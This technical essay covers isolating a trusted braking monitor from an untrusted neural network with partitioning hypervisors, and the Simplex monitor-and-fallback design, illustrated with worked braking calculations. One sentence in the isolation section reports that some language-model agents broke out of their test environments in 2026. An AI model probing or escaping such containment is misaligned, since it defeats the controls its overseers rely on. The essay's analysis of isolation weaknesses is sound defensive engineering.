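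A high value of p is hard to justify for a camera network. Tools find failures in such networks in seconds, so the probability that one has no faults at all is practically zero. A more reasonable claim would be that its faults matter so rarely that the failure rate is below the target. The calculation can be adapted to that claim, but there must still be a reason to believe it before testing starts, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that black-box methods such as random testing and robustness checks provide "very low confidence". A team that starts bootstrapping with no prior confidence and 10⁴ hours of testing therefore has only a 9% chance of getting through the first year's 10⁵ hours without a failure.

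Prior confidence is easier to justify for a small network that chooses commands from a few measured quantities, because a formal proof could supply some of it. It is also easier to justify for a conventional braking program of a few hundred lines, because reviewers can read all of it. The same 10⁴ hours of testing without failure are therefore much stronger evidence about a simple monitor than about the network it watches.

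## Isolation: protecting the trusted software from the network

A braking monitor's test results are useful only if the monitor behaves on the road as it did in the tests. If it shares a computer with a neural network, a faulty library in the network's software could overwrite the monitor's memory, or use the shared memory so heavily that the monitor finishes too late. To prevent this, isolation has to separate the trusted domain, which contains the monitor, from the untrusted domain, which contains the network. Spatial isolation must stop the untrusted domain from altering the trusted domain's memory or operating its devices. Temporal isolation must stop it from delaying the trusted domain beyond a known limit. The two domains must also exchange data only through channels that the designers set up.

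Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection*, a set of slides for developers and certifiers, gives two benchmarks for isolation. The first is that a shared computer should contain faults as well as an idealised system in which every program has its own processor and devices, with dedicated lines between them. The second, from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, requires that software in one partition have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in another. This is easier to test, because engineers can run a program beside an empty partition, then beside a badly behaved one, and compare the results.

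### Separate computers and shared ones

Aircraft designers used to get isolation with almost no extra effort, because the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions each had their own computers. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes this traditional arrangement, in which a fault in one function is unlikely to spread because the functions share very little. The drawback is that it needs a lot of hardware, as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner.

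Separation can also reduce safety. Engine thrust and pitch affect each other, but separate functions control them, and Rushby quotes an account of autothrottles and autopilots that constantly disturb each other. Newer aircraft therefore run several functions on one shared computer. A faulty function could then monopolise the processor, corrupt another function's memory or send commands to that other function's actuators, so the designers have to partition the computer to restore the protection that separation gave.

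ARINC 653 is the avionics standard for operating systems that do this. Each partition gets its own region of memory and its own slices of time. In a cycle of 100 milliseconds, for example, flight control might have the first 20 and a maintenance program the next 10. The maintenance program would lose the processor after its 10 milliseconds even if it had not finished. VanderLeest and Wright (2022) consider the partitioning of both memory and time well understood for single-core processors. But the standard defines what a partitioned system should offer, not how to build it. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools to the aerospace industry, quotes a warning in the standard that compliance does not assure robust partitioning.

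*Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (2017) reported that manufacturers still tended to put critical and uncritical components on separate hardware. Nesti and colleagues reject separate hardware for autonomous systems with tight limits on size, weight and power. Those limits are a good reason to avoid it in a small drone, but a weaker one in a car, which has room for a second small computer. A monitor with its own processor and memory would avoid most of the contention described below.

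### The two-domain layout

Casini, Biondi and Buttazzo, in *Deep Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, sketched the idea of dividing one chip into a safety-critical domain and a domain "prone to attacks and malfunctioning". Biondi and colleagues then worked out what each domain should own:

| | Untrusted domain | Trusted domain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux or similar | Small real-time system |
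| Software | Neural networks and their frameworks | Monitor, fallback controller, final choice of command |
| Sensors | Cameras and other complex sensors, simple sensors | Simple sensors |
| Other devices | GPU, network connections | Actuators |

The last entry is the most important. If Linux could also write to the brake controller, an intruder or a stray write could release the brakes just after the monitor had applied them. Because only the trusted domain can access the actuators, every command has to pass the monitor.

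Sharing the simple sensors is risky because software that can change a sensor's settings may be able to blind the monitor. Nesti and colleagues are more cautious in their prototypes. On the pendulum, only the trusted domain reads the angle sensors, and it sends the network a copy of the values. On the rover, the trusted domain owns the lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and the network's domain owns the camera.

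A hypervisor enforces the division. On an Arm chip, the processor translates each of a program's memory addresses twice, first with a table that belongs to the operating system and then with one that only the hypervisor can change. If the hypervisor's table has no entry for an address, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the hypervisor. Devices have memory addresses too, so the designers keep Linux away from the motors by leaving the motor controller out of the hypervisor's table for Linux.

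In *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Martins and Pinto (2023) study hypervisors that assign each domain its processor cores, memory and devices before the system starts and don't change them while it runs. On the pendulum's computer, for example, Linux has three cores and 2 GB of memory, and the trusted domain has one core and 256 MB.

The domains communicate through shared memory. On the rover, the trusted domain can write to one buffer, which the network's domain can only read, and a second buffer has the reverse permissions. The network's domain cannot alter a sensor reading after the trusted domain has written it, but it can change its own command at any moment, even while the monitor is checking it. The monitor should therefore copy the command into private memory, check the copy, and send that same copy to the actuators.

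### Competition for memory

ARINC 653 systems with one core let programs take turns. On a chip with several cores, both domains run all the time, but they still share the largest cache, the memory bus and the main memory. *PairSight* (2026), a study of programs that share a GPU, approximates a program's running time as

T ≈ C + N(L + Q),

where C is the time spent computing, N is the number of accesses to the shared cache and memory, L is the normal time for each access, and Q is the extra wait that a neighbour causes. The same reasoning works for ordinary processor cores. Suppose a program computes for 1 millisecond and makes 10,000 accesses of 100 nanoseconds each, for a total of 2 milliseconds. If a neighbour adds 200 nanoseconds to each access, the program takes 4 milliseconds. With only 100 accesses, it would go from 1.01 to 1.03 milliseconds. A small monitor that rarely needs the shared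 memory therefore has a natural advantage.

Martins and Pinto measured the effect on four open-source hypervisors, Jailhouse, Xen, Bao and seL4, using the same family of chip as Nesti and colleagues. They timed benchmark programs that imitate automotive and industrial software, first alone and then alongside a workload that wrote to memory constantly. The worst-affected program took a little over twice as long on Jailhouse, Xen and Bao, and 2.25 times as long on seL4.

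*Cache colouring* removes part of this delay. Some bits of a physical address determine where in the cache its data is kept. The hypervisor chooses which physical memory each domain gets, so it can give the domains addresses that map to different parts of the cache. Neither domain can then evict the other's data. With colouring, the slowdown of an image-processing benchmark fell from 105% to about 58%. About 20 percentage points of the remaining slowdown came from colouring itself, which leaves each domain a smaller cache and makes the hypervisor manage memory in smaller pieces. The neighbouring domain still caused the other 38 points, even though cache misses were back to their undisturbed level, so the domains must also compete beyond the cache, for example in the bus and the memory controller.

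*Memory-bandwidth reservation* deals with that part. Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *H-MBR*, added it to the Bao hypervisor:

1. The designers give the untrusted domain a budget of memory accesses per period, such as 50 every 10 microseconds, and divide it among the domain's cores.
2. A hardware counter in each core counts the accesses.
3. If a core exceeds its share, the counter interrupts it and the hypervisor makes it idle.
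4. A timer resets the budget at the start of the next period and wakes the core.

Without effective limits, three cores writing constantly made the most sensitive benchmark on the fourth core take 2.3 times as long. A budget of 100 accesses per 10 microseconds reduced this to 1.45 times, and a budget of 50 brought it close to normal. This protection restricts the network considerably, because neural networks need a lot of memory traffic and a budget of 50 is a twentieth of the 1,000 accesses at which the slowdown was already substantial.

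Both experiments measured the slowdown under one particular load, so their results are not upper bounds. Martins and Pinto warn that a better-tuned neighbour might cause a larger slowdown, and an intruder in control of Linux could do that tuning. How much a slowdown matters depends on how much of its cycle the trusted program needs. If everything runs 2.3 times slower, a program that normally needs 5 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond cycle will still easily finish in time, but one that needs 50 milliseconds, perhaps because it processes lidar data, will take 115 and miss its deadline.

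### GPUs and other devices

The counters in the processor cores do not count a GPU's memory accesses, and Oliveira and colleagues leave GPUs and other accelerators to future work. This is a serious gap because large networks normally run on these devices.

*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the problem on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and GPU share one memory. Four typical robot tasks, including obstacle mapping and distance estimation from two cameras, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long on the processor while a language model ran on the GPU. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the language model did not slow them at all. On the DGX Spark, restricting the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 core groups barely helped, because a few groups can already generate heavy memory traffic. The DGX Spark also has no accessible counters for memory traffic and no way to limit it directly,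 so the method of Oliveira and colleagues cannot be applied to its GPU.

Zhang and Ma divide the model's work into short pieces and start the next piece only when the processor tasks have time to spare. This method met their target of at most 2% missed deadlines in every setting they tested. That rate may be acceptable for a household robot, but it would allow a task that runs ten times a second to miss 720 deadlines an hour. The method also relies on code inside the network's software to pause between pieces. An intruder who controlled that software could remove the pauses, so the method improves performance but does not provide isolation from an untrusted domain.

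By contrast, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, on the chip tested, a network on the GPU took about 10.6 milliseconds per input however busy the processor was. The paper attributes this to hardware that isolates the GPU's memory accesses and reserves bandwidth for them. When the network ran on the processor instead, its time rose from 33.4 milliseconds at 25% load to 73.7 at 75%. The results show that hardware can protect timing well, but here it protected the GPU, whereas a two-domain design needs to protect the trusted software on the processor. Much of the slowdown on the processor may have come from programs competing for the same cores, which static partitioning prevents.

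A trusted program that itself needed the GPU could also be slowed by the neural network, even if each had its own cores. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that programs running on separate groups of GPU cores still compete for cache and memory, with slowdowns of 1.3 and 2 times in two examples. The prototypes of Nesti and colleagues avoid these GPU problems because their networks are small enough to run on ordinary processor cores. The prototypes therefore don't test the design under the memory traffic of a large vision network.

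GPUs, network cards and cameras can also read and write memory without going through the processor, using *direct memory access* (DMA). The processor's address tables do not apply to these accesses. If Linux can program a network card to write anywhere in memory, it can use the card to overwrite the monitor. Arm chips can include a separate unit, the SMMU, that checks device addresses against tables controlled by the hypervisor. If the chip lacks an SMMU, or the designer forgets to set it up, Linux can use a device to bypass the hypervisor.

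The SMMU limits where a device can write, but not how much. Martins and Pinto found that none of the four hypervisors controlled the amount of DMA traffic. They also suspect that devices slow each other down inside the SMMU, but they did not measure this. If the clock, power or reset switches for two devices sit in the same small block of addresses, the hypervisor's tables cannot give a domain access to one device's switches without the other's. Linux might then be able to turn off a device that the trusted domain needs.

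### What has to be trusted

The *trusted computing base* consists of the components whose failure could defeat the protection. Biondi and colleagues include the hypervisor and everything in the trusted domain, and assume that both are certified. The trusted computing base must also include the hardware that checks addresses and the configuration that assigns resources to domains. One wrong entry that gives Linux access to the motor controller would defeat the protection. Static partitioning helps because reviewers can check the complete configuration before the system starts.

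Engineers usually make software trustworthy by keeping it small. They must certify everything the monitor depends on to at least the monitor's own safety level. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, while Martins and Pinto counted about 8,400 in Bao, 12,000 in Jailhouse with its Linux module, and 67,000 in Xen. The seL4 kernel has nearly 15,000, and the program that manages each virtual machine adds 40,000.

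Line counts can mislead, though, because Jailhouse needs a privileged Linux system to start and manage the other domains, and that system arguably belongs to the trusted computing base. With seL4, each domain has its own copy of the managing program outside the kernel, so a flaw in the copy that serves the neural network does not endanger the monitor.

Formal proof can provide stronger evidence than size. A *separation kernel* is a small kernel that keeps partitions apart and allows only the communication its configuration permits. Engineers can write down exactly what it should do, so it suits proof much better than a neural network that processes camera images. NASA (1998) developed a formal model of partitioning for shared avionics computers, using mathematics from computer security. EURO-MILS's *MILS Architecture* describes a security design that relies on verifiable separation to run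 trusted and untrusted components together, though no standard defined what a separation kernel must contain.

seL4 has proofs that its code meets its specification and enforces its security properties. But in 2023, according to Martins and Pinto, the proofs covered only certain configurations, and none with more than one core. A designer who wanted the two domains to run side by side on separate cores could therefore not rely on them.

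Even small hypervisors have flaws. When several devices signal the processor at once, the most urgent signal should get through first. In tests by Martins and Pinto, Xen and Bao delivered signals in order of urgency, but Jailhouse and seL4's managing program delivered them in order of arrival. A trusted domain running on Jailhouse or seL4 might therefore handle a routine message before an urgent sensor signal. None of the four hypervisors came with the requirements documents and coding records that certifiers expect, although Xen's developers had begun to prepare them.

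Nesti and colleagues use a different hypervisor, CLARE, made by a company that three of the paper's seven authors list as an affiliation. They describe its security features but do not test whether an attacker could get past them. The trusted domain on their rover is also far from minimal, since it runs Ubuntu Linux, though without internet access or unneeded services. They chose Ubuntu because its existing drivers and robotics software made the lidar and motors easier to use. This is reasonable for a laboratory prototype, but it means the trusted computing base again includes the kind of uncertified software that the design was meant to exclude.

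These designs also rely on the confined component not searching for flaws in the boundary. This cannot be assumed of every AI system, because in 2026 some language-model agents broke out of their test environments.

### Four faults on the network's side

If the GPU driver crashes Linux while the car is moving, the monitor keeps running because the trusted domain has its own cores and memory. This assumes that the hypervisor, hardware and configuration are all sound. The monitor's watchdog detects that no new command has arrived by the deadline, and the fallback controller takes over. Biondi and colleagues add a health monitor in the hypervisor, which can detect the crash independently.

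The hypervisor can then restart Linux from a clean copy, an option Nesti and colleagues describe but do not test. On Martins and Pinto's board, a complete start with Linux took between 7.8 and 12.6 seconds, depending on the hypervisor. Restoring one domain may be quicker, but a car at 60 km/h covers about 130 metres in 7.8 seconds, so the fallback controller must be able to control the car without the network for at least that long.

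Suppose Linux keeps running but the network's command arrives 300 milliseconds late. The trusted domain checks the buffer at a fixed time and, if it finds no fresh command, responds as it would to a crash. It must therefore be able to tell a fresh command from an old one. One way is to number each set of sensor readings and require the network to return that number with its command. Otherwise, a command computed for an empty road could arrive after the pedestrian has stepped out and be accepted as new.

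An intruder who takes over Linux is harder to deal with, because he can do everything the untrusted domain is allowed to do. He can replace the network, flood the memory and send any command. He cannot write to the brake controller or to the monitor's memory, since neither appears in Linux's address tables. Biondi and colleagues propose a security monitor in the hypervisor that looks for signs of intrusion, such as a program making a jump that its code does not allow, and then switches to the fallback controller. Restarting from a clean copy removes the intruder's software but not the flaw that let him in, so he may soon break in again.

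In the last case, nothing on the network's side has crashed, slowed down or been attacked. The car is travelling at 60 km/h, a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, and the network sends "brake off". The command arrives on time, in the correct format and through the permitted buffer, and it corrupts nothing in the trusted domain. The trusted domain would carry it out correctly, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

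Better isolation would not prevent this. Rushby cites a distinction from a paper by certification authorities. One component is *strictly protected* from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and *safely protected* if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. Strict protection is impossible here because the network's purpose is to influence how the car moves. Separate computers would not help either. Rushby points out that functions on separate computers still exchange data, and that designers have to make each function able to detect and tolerate a faulty source. Containing the network therefore requires a monitor that compares its command with the state of the plant, and a fallback controller that can still stop the car in the remaining distance.

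## The monitor and the fallback controller: protecting the physical system from the network

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor checks only whether the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe after the actuators had carried out the network's command. This is easier than determining the right command at every moment, which would require a monitor about as capable as the network itself.

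### Safe upgrades for factories

Engineers first developed Simplex for a problem unrelated to neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because replacing it was too risky. In one anecdote, a research department found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality, but the line manager blocked it because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

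Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system. Sha and colleagues proposed *analytic redundancy*, in which two components may behave differently as long as both meet the same requirements. For example, an airliner's pressurised cabin is more comfortable than its oxygen masks, but both keep the passengers alive. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and inserted any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that the audience could improve the control but not make it worse.

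Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour-deposition process. Sha (2001) gave the idea its best-known name in the article title *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

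In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains this with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any, and a short verified program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even when the fast program fails.

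Control is harder than sorting because there may be no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks the command's consequences. It rejects any command that might take the plant to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, and lets all others through, even if they look odd.

### The recoverable set and the safety argument

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, require two things of a recoverable set R:

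1. R contains no unsafe state.
2. If the plant is in R and the fallback controller is in charge, the plant stays in R, whatever disturbances the plant model allows.

At each check, the monitor uses the plant model to compute every state the plant could reach by the next check under the network's command. It allows the command only if all of those states are in R.

The safety argument is by induction. Suppose the plant starts in R. If the monitor admits the network's command, it has already established that the plant will be in R at the next check. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback takes over, and the second property ensures that the plant will be in R at the next check. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the plant is never in an unsafe state at a check. The calculation must also cover the time between checks, since the plant could pass through an unsafe state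 and return to R before the next check.

The argument does not depend on how the network chooses its commands, so it holds whether they come from a well-trained network, a random number generator or an intruder. Designers can therefore use a network without giving it any safety credit. They still have to justify the set R, the plant model, the measured state and the trusted software, because the argument depends on all four.

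### A car approaching an obstacle

For example, a car is travelling at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The fallback controller brakes at b = 5 m/s², and for simplicity we assume the brakes act immediately. The network may accelerate the car at up to a = 3 m/s², and the monitor checks every T = 0.1 seconds.

The fallback can stop the car in time if

d ≥ v²/(2b),

which is 10 metres at this speed. The states that satisfy this inequality form the recoverable set. The spare distance, d − v²/(2b), stays constant under full braking, so a car that starts braking in the set remains in it.

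Now suppose a badly designed monitor checks only whether the present state is in the set. The obstacle is 10.5 metres away, so the monitor admits a command to accelerate. Over the next 0.1 seconds the car covers 1.015 metres and reaches 10.3 m/s. At the next check 9.485 metres remain, but stopping now takes 10.61 metres. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, and the car hits the obstacle at

√(10.3² − 2 × 5 × 9.485) ≈ 3.4 m/s.

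A correct monitor applies the stopping formula to the state the car will be in at the next check:

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The right-hand side is 1.015 + 10.609, or about 11.6 metres. This is the distance needed if the network accelerates as hard as it can. A monitor that reads the actual command can allow shorter distances, because holding the speed steady needs only 11 metres and full braking only 10. The network can then stay in control below 11.6 metres if it slows down early enough.

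Real brakes need time to act. With the European Commission's braking delays from the first section, the safe distance rises to about 14.2 metres.

Nesti and colleagues suggest a simpler monitor for plants whose unsafe situations are hard to describe with equations. Designers set a "safety envelope", such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. An envelope is often the only practical choice, but a fixed minimum distance of 10.5 metres would allow the collision above. The induction applies to an envelope only if its designers have shown that the fallback can recover from every state the network could reach before the next check.

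### Computing a recoverable set

For most plants, the recoverable set is too complicated to write as a one-line formula, so engineers usually compute a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable. The monitor then intervenes more often than necessary because the smaller set leaves out some recoverable states, but including an unrecoverable state can cause an accident.

The traditional method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the plant's state that always decreases under the fallback controller until the plant settles. For a plant with linear equations, dx/dt = Ax under the fallback, engineers can use V(x) = xᵀPx and find the matrix P by solving

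AᵀP + PA = −Q,

where Q is any positive-definite matrix they choose. The states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two state variables. V cannot rise under the fallback, so a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside.

For example, imagine a drone hovering beside a wall. Let y be its displacement in metres from its assigned position, w its speed in metres per second, and any displacement of more than 1 metre unsafe. The fallback commands an acceleration of −y − w. With Q equal to the identity matrix, the equation gives

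V = 1.5y² + yw + w²,

which changes at the rate −(y² + w²) and so decreases unless the drone is at rest in its assigned position. The largest such ellipse that stays within 1 metre has c = 1.25. The monitor then only has to compute V for the predicted state and compare it with 1.25, which takes almost no time.

But the ellipse leaves out many recoverable states. If the drone is in its assigned position and moving at 1.5 m/s, V is 2.25 and the monitor would intervene, even though the fallback would stop the drone after 0.82 metres. The fallback could recover from speeds up to 1.83 m/s at that position, while the ellipse allows only 1.12 m/s. A different Q might give a better ellipse, but the recoverable set is not elliptical.

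Reachability analysis, which verifiers also apply to networks, can find sets of other shapes. A program computes, step by step, the states the plant could reach under the fallback controller. Once a step adds no new states, the plant can never leave the set already computed while the fallback is in control. If that set also contains no unsafe state, the set is recoverable.

As with networks, the computed sets grow too wide, because the program has to enclose each one in a simple shape. If a step rotates a square by 45 degrees and the program encloses the result in an upright square, the area doubles although the plant is no less predictable. After many steps, the computed sets may include unsafe states that the plant could never reach, and the proof fails. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues,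 2026) reduces this problem by first finding a core region in which neighbouring paths of the plant converge, then using reachability analysis to add states from which the fallback provably brings the plant into the core. The program then has to follow the plant only until it reaches the core, rather than indefinitely.

Engineers can also identify the fallback controller's recoverable region using the barrier certificates described in the section on formal verification, as Yang, Islam and colleagues do in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The fallback controller is usually much easier to analyse than a network.

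### Giving control back to the network

After the fallback has taken over, the monitor must decide when the network may resume. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, the car can switch rapidly between braking and accelerating. Suppose the car is 11.6 metres from the obstacle, just under the limit for accelerating, and the network keeps commanding full acceleration. The fallback brakes for 0.1 seconds, which leaves the car at 9.5 m/s with 10.63 metres to go. At that speed the limit is 10.57 metres, so the monitor lets the network accelerate again. At the next check the distance is well below the limit, and the fallback brakes almost to a standstill. The passengers feel hard braking, acceleration and hard braking again within about a third of a second.

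The car remains safe throughout because the monitor checks every command, but rapid switching between the advanced controller and the fallback wears out actuators and may prevent the physical system from settling. Maderbacher and colleagues observed this switching in a simulation of two connected water tanks. When the tanks were nearly full, the advanced controller kept commanding more water, and control alternated between it and the fallback.

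Biondi and colleagues recommend *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for returning control to the network than for taking it away. For example, the monitor might let the network resume only when the car has 5 metres more than it needs. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor similarly returns control only when the system is "safe and stable". The stricter threshold reduces performance because the fallback stays in charge for longer than safety requires.

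Switching between several fallback controllers needs more care. Each has its own recoverable set, so one controller may be unable to recover from a state that another could handle. Alternating between two controllers can also make a plant unstable, even if each would stabilise it alone. According to Jäger and colleagues, designers can rule out this instability by showing that a measure of the plant's energy falls at every switch, or by requiring each controller to stay in charge for a minimum time.

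### Filters, blending and shields

Simplex replaces the network's command completely. A *safety filter* changes it as little as possible. The usual kind relies on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the plant is safe. The filter finds the command closest to the network's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the plant is to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

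For the braking car, h can be the spare distance d − v²/(2b). If the acceleration is u, then h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b), and the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter starts to limit the network's acceleration 26 metres from the obstacle. At 20 metres it allows no acceleration, and at 10 metres it requires full braking. The Simplex monitor does not intervene until 11.6 metres, when it brakes fully. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently, and increasing α makes it intervene later. The condition has to hold continuously, so a filter that acts only every 0.1 seconds needs extra margin.

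Jäger and colleagues object that a filter for a complicated plant must solve an optimisation problem in every control period. The solver may not finish in time, or no command within the actuators' limits may satisfy all the constraints. They also warn that filters can make commands change rapidly near the boundary. These problems are serious for some plants but not all, since the filter for the braking car is a single formula. Rapid switching can also affect Simplex, as in the water tank example.

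*Blending* takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback more weight as the plant approaches the boundary. This makes the commands smoother, but an average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the averaged command may steer straight into it.

A *shield* blocks or corrects unsafe actions in a system with a finite number of states. Maderbacher and colleagues note that a program can construct one automatically from a model of the plant and a specification. The program treats control as a game against the environment, starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing any from which the environment could force the plant into an unsafe or already removed state. From each remaining state, some strategy keeps the plant safe forever, and the shield allows only actions that keep the plant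 within these states. A Simplex recoverable set can be much smaller because it includes only states from which one particular fallback succeeds. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method suits small or simplified models.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

Stopping is a convenient fallback for a car because a stationary car satisfies the stopping formula indefinitely, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. A sceptic can reasonably say that Simplex works only for physical systems that have a safe resting state.

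The induction requires a set of states in which the fallback can keep the plant, but the plant need not be at rest in them. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws based on those of the older 747. The secondary controller flies the aircraft, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. Biondi and colleagues call such a system fail-operational, because it continues to work after a failure, as opposed to fail-safe. The fallback for an aircraft has to be much more capable than a program that applies the brakes, since the aircraft must eventually land.

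Some plants may also have to recover by a deadline. In simulations by Maderbacher and colleagues, a racing car may drive onto the kerb but must leave it within two time units, and the monitor enforces this as part of the safety specification. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing methods for designing fallback controllers do not account for such deadlines.

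The set of unsafe states can also change without warning, which is a harder problem. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, a car at 10 m/s is suddenly outside the recoverable set, and no command can bring it back. The induction still holds if the plant model includes the pedestrian's appearance as a possible disturbance, but then the car must drive slowly enough to stop within 8 metres wherever somebody could be hidden at that distance. With the numbers used above, that means at most 8.2 m/s, or 29 km/h. If the designers assume that somebody could appear 3 metres ahead, the limit falls to 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h. Designers and regulators both have to decide which surprises to cover. For example, the European requirement to avoid a crossing pedestrian at 60 km/h applies only if nothing hides the pedestrian.

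### Errors in the plant model

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5. A monitor that still uses 5 lets the network accelerate when the car is 11.63 metres from the obstacle. The car then hits the obstacle at 6.5 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

If engineers design the monitor for the worst conditions, with braking at 3 m/s², it would require 18.7 metres, which is safe on the wet road but makes it intervene 7 metres too early on a dry one. Allowing for worn brakes and a downhill slope would increase that distance. A monitor that covers every possibility may intervene too early for people to want to ride in the car.

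Jäger and colleagues therefore compute sets for different conditions in advance and have the monitor assemble the appropriate one while the system runs. A robot following a gentle curve, for example, needs less margin than it would on a sharp one. This makes the monitor less conservative but requires it to know the current conditions. An incorrect report of a dry road would be as dangerous as an incorrect plant model, so a condition should relax the limits only if a trusted source supplies it.

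Physical failures can also invalidate the model. If one brake fails, the recoverable set shrinks immediately. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lists R-Simplex as a variant of the architecture that adds a monitor for such failures and a fallback designed to tolerate them. This extends the guarantee to the failures the designers anticipated.

A proof about the model also may not hold for the physical system. Maderbacher and colleagues model a racing car as a point that can change speed instantly and travel in only 36 directions. Their method is "provable correct" for that car, but a real one might still leave the track. Jäger and colleagues went further and tested their design first in a simulation of the equations, then in a more realistic simulator with effects that the equations leave out, and finally on a physical robot. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults. Such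 tests can reveal errors in a model, but passing them doesn't prove that the model is accurate.

Simplex still depends on a plant model, as conventional controllers do, but it does not require engineers to model the network as well.

### How simple the fallback is

Sha measures a program's complexity by the number of states that engineers would have to check. For a fallback, the important measure is *residual* complexity, the part that still needs checking. A long program has none once engineers have completely verified it. By this standard, Sha counts the 747's control laws as simple because engineers had used them for more than 25 years and understood them well. But that experience came from a different aircraft, so the designers still had to justify using the laws on the 777.

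Maderbacher and colleagues complain that the original work on Simplex and many later papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. They consider this a very strong assumption, and they are right that skipping the verification loses the guarantee. Even a tiny controller can be wrong, as their introductory example shows. A fallback with three short rules must keep a variable between −3 and 8. The rules work for low values, but if the variable has reached 6 and is rising, they let it continue past 8. A reviewer reading the rules might well miss this.

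A simple fallback can also restrict the network more than a complex one would. At 10 m/s, a fallback that only brakes, at 5 m/s², needs 10 metres to avoid an obstacle. If it could also swerve, with the same acceleration sideways, it could move over by 2 metres in 0.9 seconds, while the car travels about 9 metres. At 30 m/s, braking takes 90 metres and swerving only about 27, so a fallback that can swerve would allow the network much more freedom on a motorway. But it must also check that the next lane is free and keep the car stable in the turn, which takes more than a few lines of code.

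One compromise is to have a program improve a simple fallback. When verification fails, Maderbacher and colleagues search for a "patch", a short sequence of commands that provably returns the plant to the recoverable set. In their introductory example, two commands to move down are enough. For the racing car, ten laps with repairs took 4 hours to simulate on one track and 18 on another, so they recommend making the repairs before deployment. The resulting fallback can be good without anyone designing it by hand. But engineers must trust the tool that proved each patch correct, and the finished controller may be harder for a person to review.

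### Needless interventions

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* says the monitor must guarantee safety and use the complex controller as much as possible. A monitor that always chose the fallback would be safe, but there would be no reason to install the network. Biondi and colleagues think the monitor is probably the hardest part of their architecture to design, partly because existing methods can be so conservative that they make the network ineffective.

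The monitor can only rarely be allowed to intervene needlessly. If it checks ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one needless intervention in 10,000 checks, the car would brake for no reason about every 17 minutes. For someone who drives an hour a day, limiting this to once a year would require a rate of one in 13 million checks.

Many interventions are correct, since the system is meant to brake when the network is about to cause a collision. How often the monitor intervenes therefore depends on how the network drives as well as on the accuracy of the recoverable set. A network that drives close to the edge of that set will trigger the monitor more often than one that stays well inside it.

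Maderbacher and colleagues reduce needless interventions by enlarging the recoverable set during operation. In their introductory example, the initial set runs from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller proposes moving to 4, a program proves that the fallback could recover from there and extends the set to 4, so the monitor never has to repeat that proof. On the racetracks, the first lap required many such proofs, but the number later settled at around 40 per lap.

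Another test started with no recoverable set and simulated 15,000 control cycles. When the program tried to prove small regions safe, it extended the set 2,945 times and the fallback intervened 123 times. With regions four times as wide in each direction, the program extended the set only 803 times and the fallback intervened 268 times, because larger regions are more likely to contain an unrecoverable state.

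A proof took less than a second on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a car that needs an answer within 0.1 seconds. The monitor can switch to the fallback controller while the proof runs, then use the result the next time the situation arises. Certifiers may object to a safety monitor whose limits change on the road, even if a proof supports every change. Running the proofs in a simulator and then freezing the limits would avoid this objection.

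Jäger and colleagues instead do the computationally intensive analysis in advance. They also allow several fallback controllers, so the network can operate wherever at least one of them could recover. Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst measured case, which is less than 10% of the control period. That is fast enough, but the worst case was almost 150 times the average, and the measurements don't guarantee that the module will never take longer.

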